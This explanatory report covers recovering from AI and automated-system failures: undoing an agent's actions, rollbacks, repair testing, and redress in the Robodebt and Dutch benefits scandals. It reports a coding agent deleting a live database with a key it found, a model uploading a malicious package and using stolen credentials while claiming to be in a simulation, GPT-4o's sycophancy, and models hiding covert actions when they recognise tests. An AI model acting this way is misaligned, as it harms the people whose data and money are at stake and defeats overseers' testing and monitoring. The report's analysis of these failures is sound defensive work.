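| Orders | Since 9 a.m. | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | Nothing | Restores the original order |
| 80 | The customer changed something else, such as the address | Changes back only the kettle |
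| 250 | The warehouse shipped the cheaper kettle | Sends the right one with a prepaid return label |
| 50 | The customer canceled after reading the email | Offers to reinstate the order |

If postage both ways costs $20, the 250 exchanges cost $5,000. The shop could ask the other 950 customers for their $15 back, but many would resent it. Letting them keep it costs $14,250, which brings the total to $19,250. Each extra hour before staff held the parcels would have turned another 50 free corrections into exchanges, adding $1,000.

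The shop still has to contact all 1,000 customers. It should send the correction last, when it can tell each customer what they will receive, even though strict reverse order would put it first because the email was the agent's last action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends a follow-up message when an agent has sent an email that nobody can unsend.

Some effects will not be in the agent's log. At noon, the shop's stock program registered a surge in demand for the cheaper kettle and ordered 1,000 more from the supplier. The program worked correctly, but the records it used were false. To find mistakes like this, staff have to list the other programs and people that read the orders between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. and check what each did with them.

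### A deleted database

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request wiped out the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access key on the user's computer. The key gave it access to everything in the account. The agent requested a deletion that nobody had asked for, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

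TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand, and Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Railway had recovered it by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but does not specify which copy Railway used.

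The data was therefore recoverable all along, but for at least two days PocketOS could not count on getting it back. Companies should keep at least one backup somewhere the agent's access keys don't work, and practice restoring it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, and now delays deleting the backups too. A delay like this is a simple way to make an irreversible action reversible, provided someone notices in time.

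### Which actions can run without human review?

An operator could avoid many of these problems by having a person approve every action that is hard to undo. But people can review only so much. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose a formula for choosing which actions an AI system may take by itself when it repairs cloud software:

rollback confidence = 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*)

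*B* measures how much the action could disrupt. To estimate it, a simulator runs the action on a model of the system. For every service within three connections of the target, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of the simulated time for which the service runs badly, then adds up the results. *B*max is the largest *B* among the actions being considered for that incident. The last term, *r*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily people can undo that type of action. If the score is at least 0.6, the action runs automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it.

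| Action | *r* | Score if *B*/*B*max = 0.5 | Score if *B*/*B*max = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a configuration to an earlier version | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Limit incoming requests | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Drain a service of its work | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Only the restart needs review for an action with half the maximum disruption, while everything except the configuration change needs review for the most disruptive action on the list.

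In 500 trials on a demonstration social network, the full system, including the simulator, restored service 87% of the time, compared with 64% for a model that acted without checks. It harmed 5% of the services that had been working, compared with 26% for the unchecked model. People had to review 35% of the full system's actions.

The formula is based on little evidence, since Cai and colleagues set the values of *r* from only 30 hand-labeled cases, or about six for each type of action if they spread them evenly. Dividing by *B*max also makes an action's score depend on the other actions on the list. Suppose a restart has a *B* of 5. If it is the only option, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. If the list also includes a reckless action with a *B* of 50, the same restart scores 0.91 and runs automatically, although it is no safer than before. An action that nobody can undo, with an *r*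 of 0, still passes whenever its *B* is no more than 40% of the maximum.

The formula would also need a different *B* for agents that deal with customers. A wrong refund doesn't slow down any server, so its *B* would be zero and it would get a perfect score of 1.

A fixed rule avoids these problems. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can take only reversible actions on its own and must prepare a script to undo each one before acting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also treats reversibility as the most important test for automation, because it "converts an error into a cost". However, a strict rule causes more interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, it would have required approval about 1.6 times per run. That is probably tolerable in an hour-long task but would be a nuisance in a one-minute task, and people who get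 too many requests tend to approve them without looking.

### Searching for residue

Compensating actions deal only with what responders know the system did, so responders also have to look for anything else it left behind, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff removed in July or a scheduled script that keeps paying refunds every night.

A search usually starts with the agent's log. Responders list each account the agent created and each password or key it saw, then ask the services that accept them how each was used. They compare the machines it reached with clean copies and look for scheduled jobs. If the agent published anything, they ask the host who downloaded it. Each discovery may add another account or machine to the list, so responders keep searching until they find no new leads.

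During a 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site where programmers share and download Python code. A misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This was faster than PyPI's response earlier that year to a malicious version of another package, telnyx, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes from upload to quarantine. Nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported the problem (PyPI, 2026).

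By the time PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package, 15 outside systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. Removing the package did not revoke those credentials. The company needed to replace them and check what the model had accessed, but it could not know to do so until somebody told it.

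That took longer because Anthropic did not yet know about the upload. It began reviewing its test records on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and halted its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified this incident and two others among 141,006 test runs. On July 27 it notified the three organizations whose systems its models had entered. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic also told PyPI and passed on technical details for recognizing the activity.

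In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found some that its first review had missed, including records of a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. It scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In September Anthropic reported that it had notified everyone affected, and that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

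Looking for web addresses was a sensible first step because the model's own account of events was unreliable. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

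## Repairing the model and returning it to service

After the airline has corrected its passengers' bookings and records, it still has an assistant that pays refunds under a rule that does not exist. Stopping a model does not change its weights, so if staff restart it with the same instructions, it will make mistakes about as often as before. That happened to OpenAI in July, when it rebuilt its package server but did not repair the research model.

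A restart does fix some faults. If the assistant had saved the imaginary rule in a file that it reads before each conversation, a restart that cleared the file might be enough. But an hour without failures afterwards would be weak evidence that the restart had worked. If the fault appears in one conversation in 1,000 and the assistant handles 500 in the first hour, there is a 61% chance that staff would see no failures even if the restart changed nothing.

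The table lists the main repairs, roughly from quickest to slowest. The times are approximate, and thorough testing can add to any of them.

| Repair | Typical time | What it may break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Answers that depended on the old wording | Replay the failed cases and some ordinary ones |
| Add a filter | Hours for a fixed rule, days or weeks for a trained filter | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Count the bad cases it passes and the good ones it blocks |
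| Return to an earlier version | About a day for a very large service | Improvements made since, and products that rely on them | Confirm that the old version lacks the fault and that every server runs it |
| Train the model further | Days to weeks | Unrelated behavior | Test it on cases left out of the training |
| Remove specific knowledge | Days to weeks | Knowledge of neighboring subjects | Try to bring the knowledge back |
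| Retrain from the start | Months | Anything, since the result is a new model | Repeat every test used before release |

### Instructions and filters

Every conversation with the assistant begins with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the passenger does not see. Staff could add a line telling the assistant to pay a refund only when the fare database lists the ticket as refundable. Models usually follow such instructions, but they are more likely to break them late in a long conversation or when a user argues. A new line can also have side effects. For example, the assistant might start refusing refunds to passengers whose flights the airline canceled.

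A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or the model's output before it takes effect. The airline's best filter would be a simple check in the refund tool that looks up each ticket and rejects any payment the fare rules don't allow. It would work whatever the model produced, but it would not catch the false notes in the customer files, because no database lists what each passenger agreed to.

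When no fixed rule can describe the fault, developers have to train a filter on examples, and some bad cases will get past it. The filter that Anthropic built for Claude Fable 5 in June blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that tracks which accounts keep triggering the filter can suspend them long before they make 100 attempts.

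### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If the fault arrived with an update, the developer can put the previous version back. OpenAI did this with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. (It withdrew GPT-4o itself later, for other reasons.)

The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

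The problem came from how OpenAI scored the model's answers during training. Several reward signals rate each response, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

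For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90%, the honest answer wins 7.8 to 6.3. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 7.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that decided whether a model could launch measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and launched. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, like the training, it rewarded answers that people liked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning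 that the company had deployed a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones it wanted.

The correction took about five days from the start of the release:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day. It then watched early use and read user feedback.
- **Sunday, April 27:** It was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
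- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began returning to the previous version.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** Free users had the old version back by morning, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would follow later that day.

The new instructions gave OpenAI time for the slower repair. The company took around 24 hours to roll back the model so that it could keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI says the instruction change mitigated much of the harm but gives no measurements.

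OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

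The rollback worked because a better version was available. That version was also somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback also removed the useful parts of the update.

### How often does a rollback work?

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested restoring earlier software versions on a simulated robot arm. The arm could grasp, align and place objects, and each skill was a separate software module with its own versions. Once a new version was in use, the researchers disturbed the simulation with noisy sensors, delayed movements or objects in unfamiliar positions. A monitor tracked the results and restored the previous version when they became bad enough.

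Qin and colleagues ran 240 rollback attempts, 48 for each of five random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a simulation). Rollback returned the robot to a safe, working state in about 191 attempts, or 79.6%.

A one-in-five failure rate is high for what operators treat as their safe option. But the disturbances were in the robot's surroundings, and the older version may have handled them poorly too. With GPT-4o, the fault was in the update, so rolling it back fixed most of the problem.

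The figure is therefore weak evidence of the odds for a large deployed model. Qin and colleagues argue that the same approach would suit replacing a whole model, but they tested it only on small modules in one simulated robot. The simulation could also reset the arm instantly, whereas a real arm might be holding something. When a chatbot is rolled back, it may have millions of open conversations and thousands of customers whose software relies on the newer version.

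One result is more likely to carry over. Before a new version goes into use, the researchers' system checks that recovery from a failure would still be possible. The researchers estimated from earlier records, without rerunning the experiment, that the success rate would have dropped to 58.3% without this check. The estimate fits the common-sense view that a developer should rehearse recovery before releasing an update.

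### When every earlier version has the fault

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were driving into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,871 driving systems produced between March 2022 and May 2026 and estimates that all of them had the defect. Waymo apparently had no sound version to roll back to, so it had to write a new one.

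The airline would be in the same position if every version of its model tended to invent a rule whenever the fare database returned no answer. Its developer could train the model further on examples of what to do when information is missing. This can work well, but the same weights produce everything the model does, so training that changes one behavior can change others. The assistant might become so cautious that it stopped answering simple questions about baggage. A later update can also undo the repair, so developers should keep the tests for old faults and run them on every new version.

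If other people hold the weights, they can deliberately remove the safety training, as someone had done with most of the models in the LibreAGI archive. Later repairs also do not reach copies that people have downloaded.

Sometimes the fault is that the model knows something it should not, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Unlearning adjusts the weights so that the model stops producing this knowledge but keeps the rest. The evidence that this lasts is weak. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 16 steps of further training, a tiny amount, were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. The knowledge was evidently still in the model but harder to reach. A developer who tested such a model only by asking it questions would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

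Retraining from the start is more durable, because the developer can leave out the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were also small, and retraining one of the largest takes months and a great deal of money. No developer could do it for every fault, so it makes most sense for dangers that developers can foresee before training begins.

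### How much testing a repair needs

The airline's staff would need to test the repaired assistant on about 3,000 ordinary conversations, and see no failures, to be 95% confident that its failure rate is now below one in 1,000. In a test of only 300 conversations, an unrepaired assistant would show no failures 74% of the time.

Replaying the conversations that went wrong is much more efficient. If the old version pays a bad refund in half of the replays, it has only about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten of them without a mistake. But the repair might work only on those ten conversations, so staff should also vary the routes, fares and wording. They should include passengers who are owed a refund, because an assistant that refused everyone would pass a test of only bad claims.

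After that, the airline could bring the assistant back in stages:

1. **Run it in shadow.** The repaired assistant receives real requests, but its answers go only to staff, while people continue to serve the passengers.
2. **Let it answer questions** for a small share of passengers, without the refund tool.
3. **Return the refund tool** for small amounts, with a person approving each payment.
4. **Widen its use** if errors stay below a limit that the airline set in advance, and go back a stage if they don't.

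Someone who did not make the repair should approve each stage, since the people who made it usually want to believe it worked. The shadow stage finds problems that laboratory tests miss. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, it caught 40% of all regressions detected before new versions went into use.

### Waymo's two returns to the freeway

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, according to the NHTSA filing. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the next day Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving again. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

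Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and resumed some freeway driving on June 25. Paying passengers returned on July 29, starting in Phoenix with people who had joined a list in the app, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports. Other cities were to follow.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, just over three months after passengers returned, three cars entered a construction closure on a Bay Area freeway. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

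Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them. Three of these are outside California, according to the list in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo continued trips on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. A recall here is a formal notice of a defect, and the remedy is a software update. One recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on November 6. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still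 working on the remedy. Meanwhile, the pause kept driverless cars off freeways, the only roads where the second fault mattered.

In California, the DMV decides when Waymo's cars may return to freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no timetable. Bigger changes to the service can also involve the California Public Utilities Commission, whose *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan in August, in connection with a larger operating area and a new vehicle that the DMV had approved.

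The freeway closures led to no reported collisions or injuries, and Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The ban could make some trips more dangerous if passengers take ordinary taxis instead. But the 82% figure covers driving in general, so it is weak evidence of the risk to road workers in a closed lane. Banning the cars only from freeways seems a reasonable compromise while nobody knows whether the next repair will work.

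An earlier Waymo repair shows why regulators should check whether an update worked as well as whether it was installed. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but set off again too soon. The company finished a software fix in November 2025 and confirmed in its recall filing that December that every affected vehicle had the update (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Yet most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

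The fix may have made some difference despite that count. Schools and regulators were looking harder for violations by then, and a fair comparison would require the number of times the cars met a stopped bus before and after the fix. According to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), Waymo also says it has received no school bus citations since March. Still, the later incidents show that the fault persisted in some form. It is also harder to contain than the freeway fault, because a car can meet a school bus on almost any city street.

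### When a model recognizes the test

Language models pose a further problem for testers. They increasingly recognize when they are in a test and may behave differently in real use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 extra training to stop it from taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

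Suppose a repaired model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, the measured failure rate is 0.5%. If it recognizes 99% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.01%, one hundredth of the rate in use. A developer comparing two versions could therefore conclude that one was better repaired when it was only better at recognizing tests.

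A model does not always behave better when it believes it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package while writing that it was in a simulation. A model that acts carelessly in tests can therefore do real damage if it mistakes real use for a test.

Testers can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by building tests from records of real use. Running the model in shadow makes this harder still, because the requests are real. Shadow running works less well for agents, whose second action usually depends on the result of the first. If the repaired assistant proposes to cancel a booking but nobody carries this out, staff cannot see what it would have done next. They can see that only once the assistant starts to act for real passengers, so it makes sense to begin with few passengers and small refunds. A refund tool that checks the fare rules itself also helps at this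 stage, because it blocks a bad payment whether or not the model has recognized a test.

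## Putting things right for the people harmed

Fixing a system does not help the people it has already harmed. They need redress, which means reversing wrong decisions about them and compensating them. The airline may have repaired and tested its assistant and put it back in service while a passenger who missed a wedding because of it is still waiting for compensation.

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits system show how long redress can take. Both governments had stopped the harmful practices by 2020, but in 2026 neither had finished compensating people.

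### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Australia's Department of Human Services ran it from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes the method, which went roughly like this:

1. The department obtained a person's income from the tax office.
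2. It spread that income evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight. This is called income averaging.
3. It compared the assumed income with what the person had reported.
4. If the two did not match, it told the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person didn't explain it well enough, the department recorded a debt.

Suppose a student receives benefits and earns nothing for half the year, then leaves benefits for a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight. The student earns A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,275 in all. The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging suited students especially badly because the tax year and the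 academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert witness to the official inquiry.

Robodebt used no machine learning. Its central calculation was a division.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting later benefits, keeping tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Some people went without food and some died by suicide as a result of the scheme, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action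 settlement approved* (2026).

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a document saying the plan would need new legislation. By March 3, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

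Once the scheme was running, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Pro Bono Australia describes 76 such cases beyond those already known, and says the government appealed none of them. An appeal would have produced a published ruling that other people could cite. Without such a ruling, the government kept using averaging despite losing individual cases.

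The Royal Commission, a later public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by the start of 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended improvements that April, according to Victoria Legal Aid. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports that officials stopped a 2017 review that had found many flaws, and that in 2018 a private law firm questioned whether the scheme was lawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while facing a Federal Court challenge.

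### Two settlements and a change in the law

The government promised to withdraw the A$1.763 billion in debts and refund what people had paid. It could find most of these people in its own records. An initial class action settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in June 2021, added A$112 million for about 394,000 people (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The average was less than A$285 each before legal costs.

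The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, published thousands of documents, including many that the victims' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents supported the more serious claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims applied to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second one worth up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved on June 23, 2026. Finding out what officials had known greatly increased the compensation, but it also meant that people waited five more years for the increase.

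About a fifth of the second settlement could go to lawyers, administrators and the company that helped fund the appeal. The rest is for victims, who can choose between two routes:

- **A fixed payment.** People who paid money toward an unlawful debt can receive A$1,750 without submitting evidence. Some others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss.
- **An individual assessment.** This takes longer but can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognized psychiatric illness.

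If the debts contributed to someone's death, close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can also apply for an individual assessment.

SBS News reports that about 125,000 people have registered as claimants. Even if all of them had received unlawful debts, they would be only 29% of the 433,000 people who did. The first settlement did not require people to register, and one objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realize that this one did. Registration makes a fund easier to administer, but it tends to leave out people who have moved, are ill or no longer open letters from the government. Any compensation left over returns to the government.

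The payments could also have reduced recipients' benefits or gone toward repaying other government schemes. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law to prevent this, seven days after the bill was introduced (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Department of Social Services has promised an income tax exemption by mid-2027 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Recipients must still report changes in their bank balances, which can affect their benefits.

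In *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026), the benefits agency Services Australia expects fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments for individual assessments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after robodebt stopped.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit toward childcare costs and can demand it back if it later decides they did not qualify. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory.

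The model selected people for checks, but officials decided what happened to them. Many other parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency. The authority read the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of its own share of the fees might have to return all of it. Tens of thousands of parents faced repayment demands they could not afford.

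In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo advising it to compensate a group of parents whose benefits it had stopped. The National Ombudsman publicly recommended the same that August. The strict rule lasted until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court, which had upheld it, changed its interpretation. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month.

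The Netherlands asked victims to come forward. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report from Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site. Those who passed a quick first check could receive a flat €30,000, and everyone was due a full assessment afterwards.

The first check missed many victims. By March 9, 2026, the full assessment had recognized 14,805 of them, and another 92 had been recognized after objections, according to an answer published by the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The 14,805 are about 21% of all applicants. The first check was still a reasonable way to get money quickly to people with the clearest cases, but it could be that quick only because a more careful review would follow.

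The government expected to finish the full assessments by the end of 2025, except for parents who were hard to reach. The next task is compensating people whose losses, such as losing a home or a job, exceed the flat payment. In January 2025, an expert committee recommended ways to speed this up, and the government now offers settlement agreements in ordinary cases and individual calculations in complicated ones. It aims to have compensated all parents financially by the end of 2027, according to a later document from the Eerste Kamer.

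Money is only part of the program. A progress report signed by Palmen (2026), by then the state secretary in charge of it, also covers parents' debts, help from local councils, mental health, and separate schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives. In March 2026, the finance ministry was still reporting to parliament on efforts to give parents their own files (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

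Critics do not think the program is working. In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025), Ergin, a member of parliament, complained that thousands of victims were still waiting and that some were living in poverty. Palmen replied by pointing to the first payment scheme. Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, a foundation that helps victims claim compensation, told parents the same month that for many of them recovery still felt no closer. Both sides can be right, since a family may have received €30,000 years ago and still be waiting for a larger sum that reflects what it lost.

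### What the comparison can support

Robodebt caused enormous harm with simple arithmetic, so a rule that covered only machine learning would have excluded it. In the Netherlands, a machine-learning model influenced whom officials investigated, but the large demands for money came from people applying a legal rule.

These two cases are not enough to tell whether machine learning makes such harm more or less likely. Both concern welfare benefits, and both are well documented because they became national scandals. Similar errors that a department corrected after a month would have left far less of a record.

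The Robodebt and Dutch cases suggest that an error is easier to trace when anyone can repeat the calculation. A clerk with a calculator could check a Robodebt debt against a person's payslips. The official letter gave a Dutch parent no way to work out that a risk score had led to the investigation, or which factors had raised the score. An agency that uses a learned model needs to save each score, the version of the model that produced it and the data it used. Without these records, the agency may never be able to list the people whom a faulty model selected.

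### Why each step takes so long

Redress usually starts with finding the people affected. This is quick if the error shows in the records, as it did with debts calculated from averaged income, but slow if the harm depended on how officials treated each family, because someone must then read the files.

Reversing a decision also requires working out what the right decision would have been. Some Australians with unlawful debts had been overpaid, though often by less than the government claimed. Officials had to recalculate those debts from actual fortnightly earnings. A government that wanted to act faster could cancel every doubtful debt. It would lose some money it was owed, but people who owed nothing wouldn't have to wait for a recalculation.

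By then, the wrong decision may have spread to other organisations. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud and shared information from it with other public bodies. If the airline's assistant had similarly reported a passenger to a payment company as a suspected fraudster, the airline could correct its own file in a minute, but the payment company might already have passed the warning to several banks. Staff could trace the warning only if someone had recorded each transfer.

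Compensation is slow because the fair sum for each person depends on their losses. Flat payments avoid that problem but give too little to the people the error harmed most. The Netherlands and Australia both ended up combining a flat payment with an individual assessment, which seems sensible as long as people can take the flat payment without giving up the assessment. The Dutch scheme allows this, but the Australian one makes people choose between them.

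Establishing responsibility took even longer in Australia. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped, NACC (2026) announced that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled other officials while the 2015 Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had changed. Michael West Media reports that the NACC did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

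Rules can change sooner, since lawmakers can fix a bad procedure without knowing who was to blame. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route for people to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and an agency that could audit them. The anti-corruption commission considers that the improvements made since then are sufficient to prevent the same corrupt conduct. But *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, still calls for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

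### Who should have to prove the error?

Robodebt required people to disprove their alleged debts. Some of the supposed overpayments dated from 2010–11, so people might have to produce payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed. Most of them did not know that the department had averaged their income.

The scheme also treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. Suppose the department writes to 100 people, 80 of whom owe nothing, and 30 of those 80 do not reply because they have moved, are ill or don't understand the letter. The department would record 30 false debts without learning anything about those people's earnings.

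If the agency has to prove the debt, staff must check more cases and will let some real overpayments go. But when the average claim is about A$4,100, an agency can afford to have someone spend an hour or two looking for actual earnings. A debt too small to justify that work is probably too small to justify taking money from somebody's bank account. The Royal Commission also recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection to continue. That would limit the harm from errors the agency misses.

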